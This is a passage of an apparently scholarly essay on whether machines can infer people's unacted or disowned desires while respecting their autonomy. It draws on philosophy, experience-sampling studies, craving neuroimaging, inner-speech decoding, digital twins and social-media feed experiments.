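Wright, by contrast, would respect a fearful patient's refusal. Both positions can be right if a competent person's choice has authority of its own, even when the person regrets it. Once the patient can no longer choose, others have only the patient's values to guide them. But the usual test of a predictor compares its answers with what competent people say they would choose. If fear affects what they say, a high score won't show that the predictor has identified their deeper values.

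### Russell's reply

Russell answers worries about autonomy by arguing that people want it, so a machine that served their preferences well would take that into account. His definition of preferences is broad enough to include a desire for autonomy, and *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* calls for machines that respond to human values and needs "whatever they are", including those people can't articulate. A machine might learn that Alice enjoys choosing her own hotels and let her do so, even if it could find better ones.

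This answers much of Tasioulas's criticism. In Russell's thought experiment about two films, you might get the same job in both, but prefer the film in which you chose it to the one in which a machine chose it for you. Hardly anyone would prefer the film about the drugged water supply.

Wright anticipates the reply but isn't satisfied by it. If she strongly preferred not to be manipulated, she says, the machine would at best treat her like a child refusing medicine. It would weigh her wish to decide against her other preferences. Suppose the treatment would benefit her by 10 and being overruled would harm her by 6. The machine would overrule her, for a net gain of 4. If the harm were 12, it would leave her alone. On the Kantian view, her right to refuse doesn't depend on this calculation.

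Counting autonomy as a preference also gives the least protection to people who have learned not to expect autonomy. A woman whose family has always decided everything for her may not mind if a machine does the same. Russell could fairly ask whether it would be better to force choices on people who don't want them. A busy man who tells a machine to plan all his meals may be governing his life sensibly, but he made that decision himself, and the woman may never have had the chance to decide for herself.

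The machine would also have to discover how much autonomy each person wants, which raises the original problem again because people may not act on their desire for autonomy. Someone who accepts every suggestion may be glad to be spared the trouble, or may wish they made more decisions but never get round to it.

### Staying partly unknown

If even complete knowledge of people's desires wouldn't make a machine respect their autonomy, it may be safer for machines to lack that knowledge. Hildebrandt's defence of privacy lends some support to this view. There are also practical reasons for it. A machine that knew all of a person's desires would have no further reason to defer to that person, as critics of assistance games observe, and would know exactly how to manipulate them.

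Ignorance about a person can also leave them room to change. Laitinen and Sahlgren ask whether systems that rely on past behaviour and data about groups can be sensitive to a person's capacity to author their own life. A gambler who has just resolved to quit might do better with a bank that hadn't classified him as a gambler.

Peter Strawson's essay "Freedom and Resentment" (1962) describes what people stand to lose. We normally treat other people as responsible for what they do, and so we resent them, forgive them and argue with them. When someone is severely deluded, we may instead see them as a problem of "management, treatment, and control". A doctor with a very accurate predictor might start to treat competent patients this way, and stop discussing options with them because she already knew what they would say.

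Strawson didn't think we take the objective attitude towards someone just because we believe their behaviour has causes. Close friends can often predict each other's choices, yet they still ask. So the danger may come less from the information a machine has about people's desires than from what it is allowed to do. Rules requiring it to ask before acting could protect people's choices without limiting that information.

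Staying unknown also has serious disadvantages. A machine that hasn't detected an addict's wish to quit can't help him do it. A patient who leaves no record of her wishes may receive treatment she would have hated, and some patients have no relatives who could guess what they would want. Earp and colleagues suggest that people should decide in advance, where possible, which of their data a predictor may use. A person could then choose to be known for some purposes but not others.

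But people can't easily control which of their desires stay hidden. The man who scrolls until one in the morning might refuse on principle to answer his app's questions about what he wants. The app would still record every video he watched, so it would have data on the desire he wishes he didn't act on but none on his wish to go to bed.

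## Evidence on desires that are never acted on

Li and his critics disagree about how many of people's desires never show in their behavior, and about whether a machine could detect those desires some other way. Psychologists have counted everyday desires, including those that people don't act on. Other researchers have tried to detect desires from brain signals, silent speech and personal records, without waiting for people to act on them.

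### A week of everyday desires

The best-known count comes from *Everyday Temptations* (Hofmann, Baumeister and colleagues, 2012), in which 205 adults in Würzburg, Germany, each carried a BlackBerry for a week. It went off seven times a day at unpredictable moments, and they reported any desire they felt then or had felt in the previous half hour. They rated its strength and how much it conflicted with their goals, and said whether they had tried to resist it and whether they had acted on it. They reported 7,827 desires in all, most often to eat, sleep or drink.

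People acted on 48% of these desires and tried to resist 42%. When they resisted, they acted about 17% of the time, compared with about 70% when they didn't. For every 1,000 desires, that works out roughly as follows.

| | Acted on | Not acted on | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Resisted** | 73 | 347 | 420 |
| **Not resisted** | 404 | 176 | 580 |
| **Total** | 477 | 523 | 1,000 |

The 17% and 70% are estimates from a statistical model, so the totals differ slightly from the 480 and 520 that people reported directly. By either count, more than half of the desires had not led to action. People resisted but still acted on about 73 in every 1,000 desires, or about 15% of those they acted on.

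A machine that learned only about desires people acted on would therefore miss about 520 in every 1,000. People had tried to resist about two-thirds of those. Someone who turned down a second slice of cake would probably not complain that the machine never learned they wanted it. The other 176, which people neither resisted nor acted on, are a better guide to how often a machine might have helped and didn't.

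Hofmann and colleagues learned of all these unacted-on desires by asking people, using a questionnaire that took a little over two minutes on average. The study is therefore good evidence that behaviour alone leaves out many desires, and equally good evidence against Li's stronger claim that a machine has no way of learning about them.

### Why people don't act

Hofmann and colleagues presumed that when people didn't act on a desire they hadn't resisted, something external had usually prevented them. Milyavskaya, Saunders and Inzlicht (2021), in *Self-control in daily life*, checked this by asking 197 people, mostly Canadian students, whether they'd had an opportunity to satisfy each desire. The participants reported 4,462 desires over a week. The next table scales the results to 1,000 desires, assuming that nobody acted without an opportunity.

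| What happened | Desires per 1,000 |
|---|---|
| No opportunity to act | 332 |
| Resisted at least slightly, and didn't act | 180 |
| Didn't resist, and didn't act | 14 |
| Resisted at least slightly, and acted | 253 |
| Didn't resist, and acted | 220 |

People acted on about 47% of their desires, almost the same proportion as in Würzburg. When they had an opportunity to satisfy a desire and didn't resist it, they nearly always acted on it. Most of the desires they didn't act on in this study were ones they couldn't satisfy at the time, such as a craving for chocolate with none in the house. A machine that could supply what was missing, for example by ordering chocolate, might help with many of these.

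A machine shouldn't always help, though. In about 88 of the 332 cases without an opportunity, people said they had arranged their surroundings so that they couldn't satisfy the desire, as Gul and Pesendorfer's diner did by choosing a vegetarian restaurant. If a man deliberately keeps chocolate out of his house, delivering some would undo his effort. The absence of chocolate is also a clue to a desire he isn't acting on, but a machine would have to tell whether he was avoiding it or had forgotten to go shopping.

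The two studies differ sharply on how often people act despite resisting. In the Canadian data, people had resisted more than half of the desires they acted on, compared with 15% in Würzburg. Hofmann and colleagues asked for a yes or no answer about resistance, while Milyavskaya and colleagues used a seven-point scale and counted anything above the lowest point as resistance. Someone who hesitated briefly before opening a bag of crisps might have answered "no" in Germany and "2" in Canada. The 15% is therefore a figure for fairly definite resistance, and we can't assume it holds for people in general.

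The same caution applies to the 48%. *Beyond Resistance* (Wenzel, Friese and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed four later sets of data from 559 people. On a scale from 0 to 100, the average scores for acting on desires were 38, 48, 53 and 74. The 74 comes from Milyavskaya and colleagues' data, and is probably higher because those data cover only desires that people had an opportunity to satisfy.

### What the count leaves out

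These studies counted a desire as not acted on if the person had not acted on it by the time they reported it. A woman who wanted coffee when her phone buzzed at ten o'clock may have made some at ten past. Hofmann and colleagues point out that some people may also have given in to a desire after reporting that they had resisted it. However, eating one square of a chocolate bar counted as acting on the desire to eat the bar.

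The method is also better at finding urges than long-standing wishes. Hofmann, Vohs and Baumeister (2012) report in *What People Desire, Feel Conflicted About, and Try to Resist*, a companion paper on the same data, that the phone prompts covered cravings, urges and longings. Someone who has wanted to learn the piano for 20 years may not feel a longing for it in a particular half hour. When people said that a desire conflicted with something else they wanted, such as passing an exam or getting fit, the researchers recorded that other thing as a goal. They recorded 7,573 of these goals. Many of them are also desires in Frankfurt's broad sense, and often the ones people would most like to be moved by. The study therefore probably undercounts desires like the man's wish to ring his brother.

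Resistance is only a rough sign of a second-order volition. An employee who resists napping at his desk may not mind being someone who naps, and may just be afraid of his manager. In Würzburg, people resisted more at work than on average. Someone who gives in without resisting may still wish the desire hadn't moved him. People who tried to resist using media, such as email or social networks, gave in 42% of the time, the highest rate for any kind of desire.

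Finally, nobody can report a desire they haven't noticed, and some people may have left out desires that embarrassed them. Frankfurt allows for desires that people sincerely deny having. The study doesn't measure how many such desires there are, and a longer questionnaire wouldn't either. To find them, a machine would need evidence that doesn't depend on what people say about themselves.

### Brain signals of craving

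Craving is the desire that researchers have tried hardest to detect without relying on what people say. In 2023, Leonie Koban, Tor Wager and Hedy Kober used scans of 99 people to build what they called the Neurobiological Craving Signature. People looked at pictures of drugs or food in a brain scanner and rated how much they craved what they saw. A program learned which pattern of brain activity accompanied high ratings. The pattern gives a weight to each small region of the brain, so that a new scan produces a score:

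Craving score = sum over all regions of (weight × activity)

By comparing people's scores for drug pictures and food pictures, the researchers could tell drug users from non-users with 82% accuracy.

Löfberg, Harp and colleagues (2026), in *The neurobiological cravings signature (NCS) as a predictive neuromarker of clinical outcomes*, applied the same weights to 39 Swedish patients who had been dependent on alcohol. The scores accounted for about 29% of the variation in the craving patients reported on the day of the scan. Over the next 12 weeks, 30 of the patients relapsed into heavy drinking. With the best cut-off, the score correctly identified 20 of those 30 and wrongly identified 2 of the 9 who didn't relapse.

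The scores correctly predicted whether 27 of the 39 patients would relapse. Predicting that every patient would relapse would have been right for 30, but it would not help a doctor decide whom to watch. The scores did carry some information, since 19 of the 20 patients with higher scores relapsed, compared with 11 of the 19 with lower ones. But the researchers chose the cut-off between higher and lower scores using the same patients, so it would probably do worse with new ones.

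It is also unclear how much the scan adds to simply asking patients about their craving. The link between score and relapse weakened when Löfberg and colleagues accounted for the craving patients reported. They still think the score captures something that reported craving doesn't, because reported craving didn't reliably predict relapse by itself and adding it to the score didn't improve the prediction. With 39 patients, it is hard to tell whether they are right.

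An earlier study of alcohol patients, *Ketogenic diet reduces a neurobiological craving signature in inpatients* (Wiers, Manza and colleagues, 2024), found lower signature scores in patients on a ketogenic diet, which is very low in carbohydrates, than in those on a standard diet. But the scores had no detectable relationship to how much patients said they craved or wanted alcohol. The scans may have picked up cravings that some patients didn't notice or admit, or they may have been measuring something else. The same doubt will arise whenever a machine's output indicates a desire that the person denies, because the disagreement looks the same whether the machine is right or wrong.

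Scans have predicted craving for methamphetamine less accurately. Mahdavi-Doost, Soleimani and colleagues (2025), in *Craving Prediction From fMRI Drug Cue Reactivity in Methamphetamine Use Disorder*, recruited 69 men in treatment, excluded 18 with incomplete data, and trained a new model on most of the rest. The men had rated their craving from 1 to 4. The model's predictions had a correlation of only 0.22 with those ratings, which corresponds to about 5% of the variation. Its typical error was 0.98 points. Because the researchers calculated the error separately for each of the four ratings and then averaged the results, always guessing 2.5 without using the scans would have given an error of 1.0.

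Electrodes inside the brain give a much clearer signal, though only a handful of people have them. *Pilot study of responsive nucleus accumbens deep brain stimulation for loss-of-control eating* (2022) describes two patients with severe obesity and binge eating disorder who had electrodes in the nucleus accumbens, a region involved in reward. Slow electrical rhythms there became stronger during the food cravings that came before a binge, and the implant used these rhythms to time its stimulation of the region. Over six months, the patients lost weight and had better control of their eating.

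These implants respond to a desire before the patient acts on it, and they work against that desire. The patients wanted this, as they had made clear by asking for treatment, but the implants could not have detected that from the rhythms.

The signal can also be fairly specific. *Accumbens connectivity during deep-brain stimulation differentiates loss of control* (2023), which also studied two patients, reports that a program could distinguish these cravings from ordinary hunger and from sleep with more than 88% accuracy. But the signal may not be stable. *Central nervous system effects of GLP-1 receptor agonists*, a 2026 review, describes a third patient taking the obesity drug tirzepatide. For several months, the patient had fewer episodes of severe preoccupation with food, and the rhythm no longer distinguished them from other times. Later, the episodes and the rhythm both returned. A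 machine that relied on the rhythm alone would have missed any episodes during those months.

Wristbands would be far more practical than scanners or surgery. They can record heart rate, sweating and movement all day, and researchers have used such data to try to predict craving in people recovering from addiction. But the same changes occur with stress, exercise and hot weather, so the program usually needs the wearer to report which ones came with craving.

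Brain scans also depend on what people report, because programs learn what craving looks like from people who say they are having one. Such a program might then recognise cravings that other people don't mention, just as a doctor who learned about broken wrists from patients in pain can spot one in a patient who insists that nothing is wrong. But the doctor can confirm the diagnosis with an X-ray, and there is no equivalent test for desires.

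### Decoding inner speech

People often put their desires into words without saying them aloud. If a machine could read those words, it might learn, before a man told anyone or picked up the phone, that he wanted to ring his brother.

*Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses* (Kunz, Krasa and colleagues, 2025) reports a study of four people who had lost clear speech, or all speech, through motor neurone disease or a stroke. Each had small arrays of electrodes in the part of the brain that controls movement. The researchers found that imagining a word produced a weaker version of the activity recorded there when participants tried to say it. Three of the participants then silently said sentences shown on a screen while a computer decoded them in real time.

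With a 50-word vocabulary, the computer got 14% to 33% of the words wrong, depending on the participant. Two participants tried a 125,000-word vocabulary, and the error rate ranged from 26% to 54%. *Decoding silent reading from non-invasive EEG* (2026) regards results like these as settling whether inner speech can be decoded at all.

Repeating a sentence on request is very different from thinking one's own thoughts, so Kunz and colleagues also looked for inner speech that nobody had asked for. One participant memorised a row of three arrows and then moved a joystick in the same directions. The researchers could partly decode the directions while she was remembering them, presumably because she was silently repeating something like "up, right, up". They couldn't decode the directions when she memorised a drawing of the same movements instead. In another task, two participants counted coloured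 shapes, and the numbers that the computer decoded tended to rise as the count went on.

The researchers then prompted people to think about things like a favourite food or a quotation from a film. The computer produced more words than when people tried to clear their minds, but most of the output was gibberish. Nobody could decode complete, intelligible sentences from free thought. So in late 2025 a machine could read some of what a willing person deliberately said in their head, but very little of their spontaneous thought.

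Results are much weaker without surgery. In *Inner-Speech Decoding from EEG Across Three Corpora Under a Fixed Architecture*, Suva, Sajin and colleagues (2026) used scalp-electrode recordings of 17 people from three existing collections. Their program only had to decide which of a few words a person was thinking.

| Collection | People | Possible words | Correct | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
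| Thinking Out Loud | 10 | 4 | 39% | 25% |
| BISpeech | 4 | 8 | 21% | 12.5% |
| SyncSpeech | 3 | 8 | 26% | 12.5% |

Suva and colleagues tried ten decoders, including a large one that other researchers had already trained on brain recordings. All ten performed about equally well on each dataset. They conclude that signal quality and the small amount of data limit performance more than the choice of model does. If so, more capable AI won't be enough to let a headset read minds.

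Even a perfect decoder of inner speech would produce words that someone would still have to interpret. A man who thinks "I could murder a drink" may want one, or he may be remembering a line from a film. Many desires never become words. As evidence of desire, inner speech is therefore most like an answer that a person hasn't given aloud. It could help a machine with desires that people keep to themselves, but much less with desires they haven't noticed.

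A machine that captured desires people never act on would take away their choice to keep those desires private. Kunz and colleagues tested a safeguard that keeps an inner-speech decoder locked until the user silently says a keyword. With one participant, the system correctly identified whether she had said it 98.75% of the time. They also trained a decoder of attempted speech to ignore inner speech. Both methods leave people some control over what a machine learns about them, which matters if autonomy depends partly on keeping some things private.

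### Simulating particular people

A machine may not need to detect a desire in someone's head if it can work out what that person would probably want. On one measure, a social survey, the interview-based language models from 2024 predicted people's answers about 85% as accurately as those people reproduced their own answers when asked again.

Such figures can make a model seem to have more information about individuals than it does. Suppose 80% of people say they would rather have a longer holiday than a small pay rise. A model that gave this answer for everyone would be right 80% of the time, but wrong about everyone who wanted the pay rise. To serve a particular person, a machine needs information about how that person differs from others.

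Peng, Toubia and colleagues (2025) studied those differences in *A Mega-Study of Digital Twins*. A digital twin, in this research, is a language model given a large amount of information about one person and told to answer as that person would. The researchers ran 19 studies with members of an American survey panel and their twins, and compared the answers on 164 measures. The correlation between people's answers and their twins' answers averaged about 0.2, and the twins varied less than the people did. Detailed information about someone helped a model predict how that person would compare with others, but did little to help it predict their exact answers.

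The 85% and 0.2 figures differ partly because researchers measured different things. The first covers answers that many people share, while the second depends on correctly predicting the differences between people. Interviews may also give a model more information than questionnaires do. But a model trained on what most people say is likely to miss an unusual desire that someone has never acted on. If an accountant has always wanted to be a stand-up comedian and has told nobody, a twin built from his records would probably predict a more common desire, such as wanting a longer holiday.

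### Testing a machine on desires that nobody has reported

None of these studies tested a machine on desires that people had neither acted on nor reported to anyone. Digital twins come closest, because researchers check them against answers the twins haven't been given. But people still have to give those answers before researchers can score the twins. Researchers likewise need ratings to check craving scores and a script to check decoded sentences.

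Researchers could fairly easily fill part of the gap using Hofmann and colleagues' method. Just before each signal, a machine could record a guess about what the person wanted, based on data from their phone or wristband. The person would then report their desires as usual, and researchers would score the guesses only on desires that the person hadn't acted on or mentioned before. The machine would have to do better than a program that used only the time and day of the week. Such a program could get some of the answers right, because people in Würzburg most often wanted coffee on Monday mornings and alcohol on Saturday nights.

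This would show whether a machine could find desires before people mentioned them, but not whether it could find desires people were unaware of or denied. For those, researchers would need later evidence that didn't come from the same reports or signals the machine used. They could have the machine make secret predictions for a large group, then give each person an unexpected opportunity, such as a free piano lesson or a ticket to an open-mic night. Half would get the opportunity the machine predicted they would want, and half would get one it predicted for somebody else.

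Suppose 30% of the first group accepted and 20% of the second did. The 20% shows how many people will accept almost anything free, and the extra 10 percentage points would be evidence that the machine had learned something about individuals. The predictions would have to be kept from the participants, because telling a woman that she secretly wants to play the piano might make her want to.

Even if a machine correctly predicted who would accept a piano lesson, researchers might not be sure whether those people already wanted to play or only started wanting to when they sat down at the keyboard. Researchers could reduce this doubt by looking for earlier evidence that the machine hadn't used, such as an old diary or a friend's recollection, but many people wouldn't have any.

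False alarms would be a problem even for a machine that passed the test. Suppose that one person in ten has a particular unreported desire, and that a detector is as accurate as the craving score was at identifying relapse, catching 67% of those who have the desire and wrongly flagging 22% of those who don't. Among 1,000 people, it would flag 67 of the 100 who have the desire and about 200 of the 900 who don't:

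P(has the desire | flagged) = 67 ÷ (67 + 200) ≈ 25%

Three out of four people the machine flagged as having the desire wouldn't have it. If the machine asked them, most could correct it in a few seconds. If it acted without asking, it would mostly serve desires that didn't exist. Someone who sincerely denied a desire the machine had correctly detected would give the same answer as the people it had wrongly flagged.

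## Evidence on desires that people act on and wish they did not

Researchers have used experiments to study how much of their behaviour on social media people would disown, and whether a feed designed around users' own wishes would serve them better. Social media companies keep detailed records of what users do, but those records don't show either of these things.

### How much screen time people would rather not spend

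In *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021) gave people a way to restrict their future behaviour and measured how much they used it. In 2020 they recruited about 2,000 American adults and asked them to install Phone Dashboard, an Android app that recorded screen time. They focused on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers, which participants found especially tempting. Before the experiment, participants spent an average of 153 minutes a day on these six combined.

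A randomly chosen group could also set daily time limits for each app, which took effect the next day. When the time ran out, Phone Dashboard blocked the app. Some people couldn't override the block, while others could request extra time, which came either immediately or after 2, 5 or 20 minutes. The researchers encouraged people to set limits that matched the screen time they said would be ideal, but didn't require or pay them to set any.

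About 89% of the group set a limit below their earlier use at some point, and 78% still had a limit in place more than three weeks after the final survey. Over 12 weeks, the group used the six apps for 22 minutes a day less than people without the feature, or 16% less. On average, people in the group were willing to give up $4.20 to keep the feature for another three weeks.

Setting a limit on tomorrow's scrolling is like choosing a restaurant that doesn't serve burgers, since both guard against a later temptation. Hardly anyone in Toussaert's laboratory seemed to expect to give in to temptation and want to prevent it, but most people acted as though they expected and wanted this with their own phones.

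People didn't always stick to the limits they set. The limits would have cut 53 minutes a day from their earlier use of all apps, but use of the six main apps fell by only 22 minutes, mostly because people took extra time. A machine would have to decide whether the limit or a request for ten more minutes the next evening better reflected what the person wanted. The request might come from the temptation the limit was meant to control, or from a need to answer an urgent message.

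Allcott and colleagues estimate that self-control problems cause much more than 22 minutes of use, because these apps are habit-forming. They paid some participants $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use, and those participants used the apps 56 minutes a day less. They still used the apps 19 minutes a day less than others in the three weeks after the payments ended, and 12 minutes a day less in the following three weeks.

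A simple calculation shows how habit can enlarge the effect of a limit. Suppose the limit saves 22 minutes a day by itself, and 54% of the saving in one period carries over into the next because the habit has weakened. The daily saving, s, then settles where:

s = 22 + 0.54s, so s = 22 ÷ 0.46 ≈ 48

The 54% is an invented figure that reproduces the researchers' answer. In their own, more detailed model, self-control problems account for 48 minutes a day, or 31% of use. The researchers measured the 16% fall directly in the experiment, but the 31% depends on assumptions about how habits build up and fade. They also assumed that the limits removed self-control problems completely, which probably makes the estimate too low. Most of the other assumptions they tried gave a higher estimate.

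Participants differed widely from this average. *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026), which later summarized the experiment, attributes less than 10 minutes of daily use to self-control problems for 22% of participants, and more than 100 minutes for 13%. About 42% of participants had said they didn't want to change how much they used their phones. A machine that assumed everybody wanted to use their phones less would therefore be wrong about many people.

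People can also overuse an app and still be better off with it. Allcott and colleagues put the cost of overuse at about $20 billion a year for American social media users, but cite estimates that individual platforms are worth between $50 billion and more than $300 billion a year to those users. People who were paid to use the apps less reported slightly higher wellbeing, mainly because they could concentrate better. The limits had no clear effect on overall wellbeing.

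These figures may not describe people today, because the experiment took place early in the pandemic and short videos have become far more popular since. The participants weren't representative of American adults, although adjusting for their demographics raised the estimate. The surveys also guided participants through setting their limits, and the researchers think offering the feature without this guidance would have had a smaller effect.

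Economists count phone use as a self-control problem if it exceeds what people would have chosen in advance. This is close to acting on an unwanted desire, but not the same. A woman might plan to spend ten minutes on her phone, spend an hour talking to an old friend, and be glad she did.

### What engagement-based feeds show people

The screen-time experiment shows that people would rather use these apps less, but it doesn't show whether the feeds pick posts that people would rather not see. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, tested this with 806 Twitter users. For each person, they collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. They mixed the two sets and asked whether the person wanted to see tweets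 like each one.

Overall, people rated the tweets the algorithm selected slightly higher than recent tweets from accounts they followed, by 0.06 standard deviations. But they rated the political tweets it selected 0.18 standard deviations lower, and those tweets expressed much more anger. In earlier experiments at Twitter, people spent more time on the platform with the algorithm than without it.

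These results support Brown's criticism of feeds as it applies to political content, but not to everything a feed shows. They also concern only one kind of answer, and someone may want to see more tweets like the one they just read while wishing they spent less time on Twitter.

For *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026), Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia interviewed 20 Americans aged 19 to 24 who said they wanted high-quality news but often engaged with posts from unreliable sources. The researchers excluded people without such a gap, so the interviews can't show how common it is. Some of the gap may also come from mistakes, since a reader who doesn't know that a source is unreliable can click on it without wanting to read unreliable news.

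### Recommending what people would ideally want

In *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*, Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues (2023) built a recommender that predicted which news articles people would like to want, and another that predicted which ones they actually wanted.

They first showed 898 people posts about 52 articles. For each article, people indicated whether they were inclined to read it now or save it for later, and rated how much they actually wanted to read it and how much they would ideally want to. The researchers then trained programs to predict both ratings for ten of the articles from people's reactions to the other 42.

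In the main experiment, new participants reacted to the same 42 articles, and each then received one recommendation. Nobody asked them about their ideals, so the programs had to predict these from their reactions, using what they had learned from other people. The same reactions supported separate predictions of what people wanted and what they would like to want, which is a problem for Li's claim that behaviour reveals only effective desires. However, the reactions came from a survey, not from ordinary browsing. Saving an article for later may also have been especially informative, since it resembles the choices between distant rewards that Noor recommends studying.

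The next table compares results for the 2,504 people to whom the two programs would have recommended different articles. The ratings use seven-point scales.

| | Recommendation based on actual preferences | Recommendation based on ideal preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Chose to read the article | 52% | 40% |
| Enjoyed reading it | 4.02 | 3.52 |
| Felt better off for having read it | 3.20 | 3.91 |
| Felt their time was well spent | 3.87 | 4.26 |
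| Would use the service again | 3.30 | 3.48 |
| Would pay per month | $1.84 | $2.19 |

People enjoyed their reading somewhat less but felt they had gained more from it. For example, the program based on ideals was more likely to recommend tips on personal finance, while the other was more likely to recommend a story about a paternity scandal.

The experiment was large, but it tested only one recommendation per person. Everyone also had to read the recommended article, whether or not they had chosen it, while in an ordinary feed the finance tips would benefit only the people who opened them. People who say they would use the service again might also change their minds after a month of finance tips, particularly if another app offered stories like the one about the paternity scandal.

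### Asking about single posts or about the whole feed

Milli and colleagues also tried ranking tweets by what people said they wanted. From about 20 tweets that each person had rated, they chose the ten the person most wanted to see more of. The resulting feed contained less anger and partisanship than Twitter's and made people feel happier. But almost all of the reduction in partisanship came from showing fewer tweets from the other political side. The feed contained less hostility towards the reader's own side than Twitter's did, and about as much towards the other side.

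This kind of ranking could fail Li's news reader, who wants to see more conservative counterpoints. If the app asked about one conservative article at a time, the reader might say no to each, and the app would then remove them all. The reader's second-order volition concerns the balance of the whole feed, so the app would need to ask about that as well. The result might also have been different with more than 20 tweets to choose from, since people may welcome civil posts from the other side if there are some to show. When the researchers broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets, they greatly reduced hostility while still showing people posts from the other side.

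In *Social Media Feed Elicitation*, Popowski, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked people to describe a whole feed in their own words. The researchers found that people struggle to do this well because they don't foresee the choices involved in designing a feed. Someone who asks for "funny posts" may not have considered how much sarcasm they want.

The 400 participants each wrote a description of a feed for the social network Bluesky. A language model then interviewed some of them about what the feed was for, which topics it should cover, and what would make a post more or less welcome. The others got similar guidance in writing and revised their descriptions alone. Among those interviewed, 48% preferred the resulting feed to the one based on their first description, 29% preferred the original, and 23% were neutral. Those who worked alone were almost evenly divided.

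The interview therefore helped some participants, but not all. It may have uncovered wishes they already had, or it may have helped them form new ones, as Slovic's work would suggest. Participants judged only a sample of posts, so the study can't show whether they would still want the new feed at the end of a tiring day.

People can already use similar feeds. Bluesky lets outsiders build them, and Popowski and colleagues report that tens of thousands are available, some with tens of thousands of users. A man who wants to read more science could choose a science feed on Sunday, and it would still be there on Monday night, although he could switch to something else.

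### Feeds designed to improve society

In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment on the real feeds of 9,386 people using Facebook, Reddit and X on desktop computers. Over six months around the 2024 American presidential election, they compared five new ranking methods with the platforms' own. One method favoured compassionate and well-reasoned posts, and another added news from reliable sources with a range of political views.

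Taken together, the new methods slightly reduced hostility between supporters of the two parties. On a 100-point scale, the gap between how people felt about their own party and the other one narrowed by about 1.5 points. Active use fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit, and rose by 0.32 on X. So a platform can change what it promotes without users spending much less time on it.

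But users reported slightly worse experiences, and the researchers found no effect on wellbeing. The researchers had promoted content they thought would benefit society, rather than content each user had asked for. A feed can serve a worthwhile purpose and still neglect what its users want to be moved by. Someone who had asked for less politics, for example, might have disliked even a compassionate political post.

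### Whether the controls work

Platforms also let people object to particular recommendations. Liu, Wu and Resnick (2023), in *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos*, tested YouTube's controls in 2022 using automated accounts. Each account watched 40 videos on one topic, such as left-wing politics, and then repeatedly used one method to remove that topic from its recommendations. Clicking "Not interested" worked best, removing an average of 88% of the unwanted recommendations from the home page. None of the methods significantly changed the recommendations shown beside a playing video.

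In a survey of 300 American YouTube users by the same researchers, 44% didn't know that the button existed, so it couldn't help them. Of those who knew about it, about 83% had used it to remove unwanted recommendations. That is roughly 46% of everyone surveyed (0.56 × 0.83).

Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, ran a similar test on TikTok's mobile app, where people reach the "Not interested" button by opening the share menu or pressing and holding the video. They copied one automated account's viewing history to several others, so that they could treat accounts with identical histories differently and see how their feeds changed.

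Each account first watched every video it saw on one topic (cooking, fitness or sports betting) and skipped everything else. Some copies of the account then skipped videos on that topic too, while others marked them "Not interested". Both methods reduced the number of such videos, but marking them usually worked better. In the last stage, some accounts went back to watching the videos, and many of their feeds soon filled up with them again, though less often for sports betting.

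Whether that is a fault depends on why the person started watching again. A man who has regained his interest in cookery videos will be pleased to see them return, but someone trying to stop gambling may want the app to remember his earlier request to stop showing gambling videos. Both give the app the same signals, so it would have to ask the user why he started watching again.

"Not interested" also describes many unwanted desires poorly. The man who scrolls until one in the morning is very interested in the videos and wishes he weren't, at least at that hour. If he presses the button, the app may replace them with others he finds just as hard to stop watching. A time limit suits him better because he can set one without pretending to dislike what he watches.

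### Whether feeds keep people tied to past choices

Unlike Li's news app, real feeds seem to let people show that they have changed. Liu and colleagues found that one topic never took up more than half of an account's YouTube recommendations, even after the account had watched 40 videos on it. On TikTok, accounts could noticeably change their feeds over the course of 200 videos.

However, unlike Li's reader, the automated accounts always acted on their new instructions. A person who wants to stop watching fitness videos may keep watching them. The tests therefore show that feeds respond to changes in behaviour, but not that they respond when people have only changed what they want to want.

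An algorithmic feed can also affect people after they stop using it. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that randomly assigned American users of X to its algorithmic feed or a chronological one for about seven weeks in 2023. Of the 4,965 people who finished, some had to switch feeds and others stayed with the one they already used.

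People who switched from the chronological feed to the algorithm became somewhat more conservative in their policy priorities and their views on current events. They also became more likely to follow conservative accounts (11.7% did, compared with 8.0% of those who stayed on the chronological feed). Switching in the other direction had no comparable effect. The researchers found that the algorithm led people to follow conservative activists, whom they kept following after it was switched off. Neither switch had a significant effect on which party people supported or how hostile they felt towards the other party.

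This is a different kind of lock-in from the one Li describes. His app bases what it shows readers on their own past choices, whereas X's algorithm promoted conservative posts and influenced whom people chose to follow. The algorithm might have served a liberal reader who wanted to see more conservative posts better than the chronological feed, but it could also have led a reader who didn't want them to follow accounts they would never have looked for. We would need to know whether readers were glad to have found those accounts to judge whether the algorithm reduced their autonomy, and the experiment didn't measure this.

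Other studies have found little evidence of lock-in. Gauthier and colleagues cite research on YouTube and Google's search engine that found few signs of filter bubbles, in which people see only what matches their existing views. They also cite a large study during the 2020 election, in which replacing the algorithmic feeds on Facebook and Instagram with chronological ones had no detectable effect on political attitudes. They point out that the algorithms could still have had an effect earlier, since switching one off may not undo its effects.

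*Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (2026) describes an experiment with 8.5 million Netflix users, in which better recommendations shifted viewing away from a few very popular titles towards a larger number of moderately popular ones. It also reports that people watched more and relied more on the recommendations.

That result describes viewers as a group, so individuals could still have become more set in their ways. Suppose a hundred people used to watch the same ten hits, and each now watches a different series about a favourite hobby. The group's viewing has spread from ten titles to a hundred, but each person's has narrowed from ten to one. To test Li's concern directly, researchers would need to follow people who had said they wanted something new and see whether it ever reached them.

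### Assistants that take instructions

A person could tell an AI assistant about that kind of change in a single sentence. The assistant may also have access to their calendar, messages and spending, in which case it has to reconcile what they say with what they usually do.

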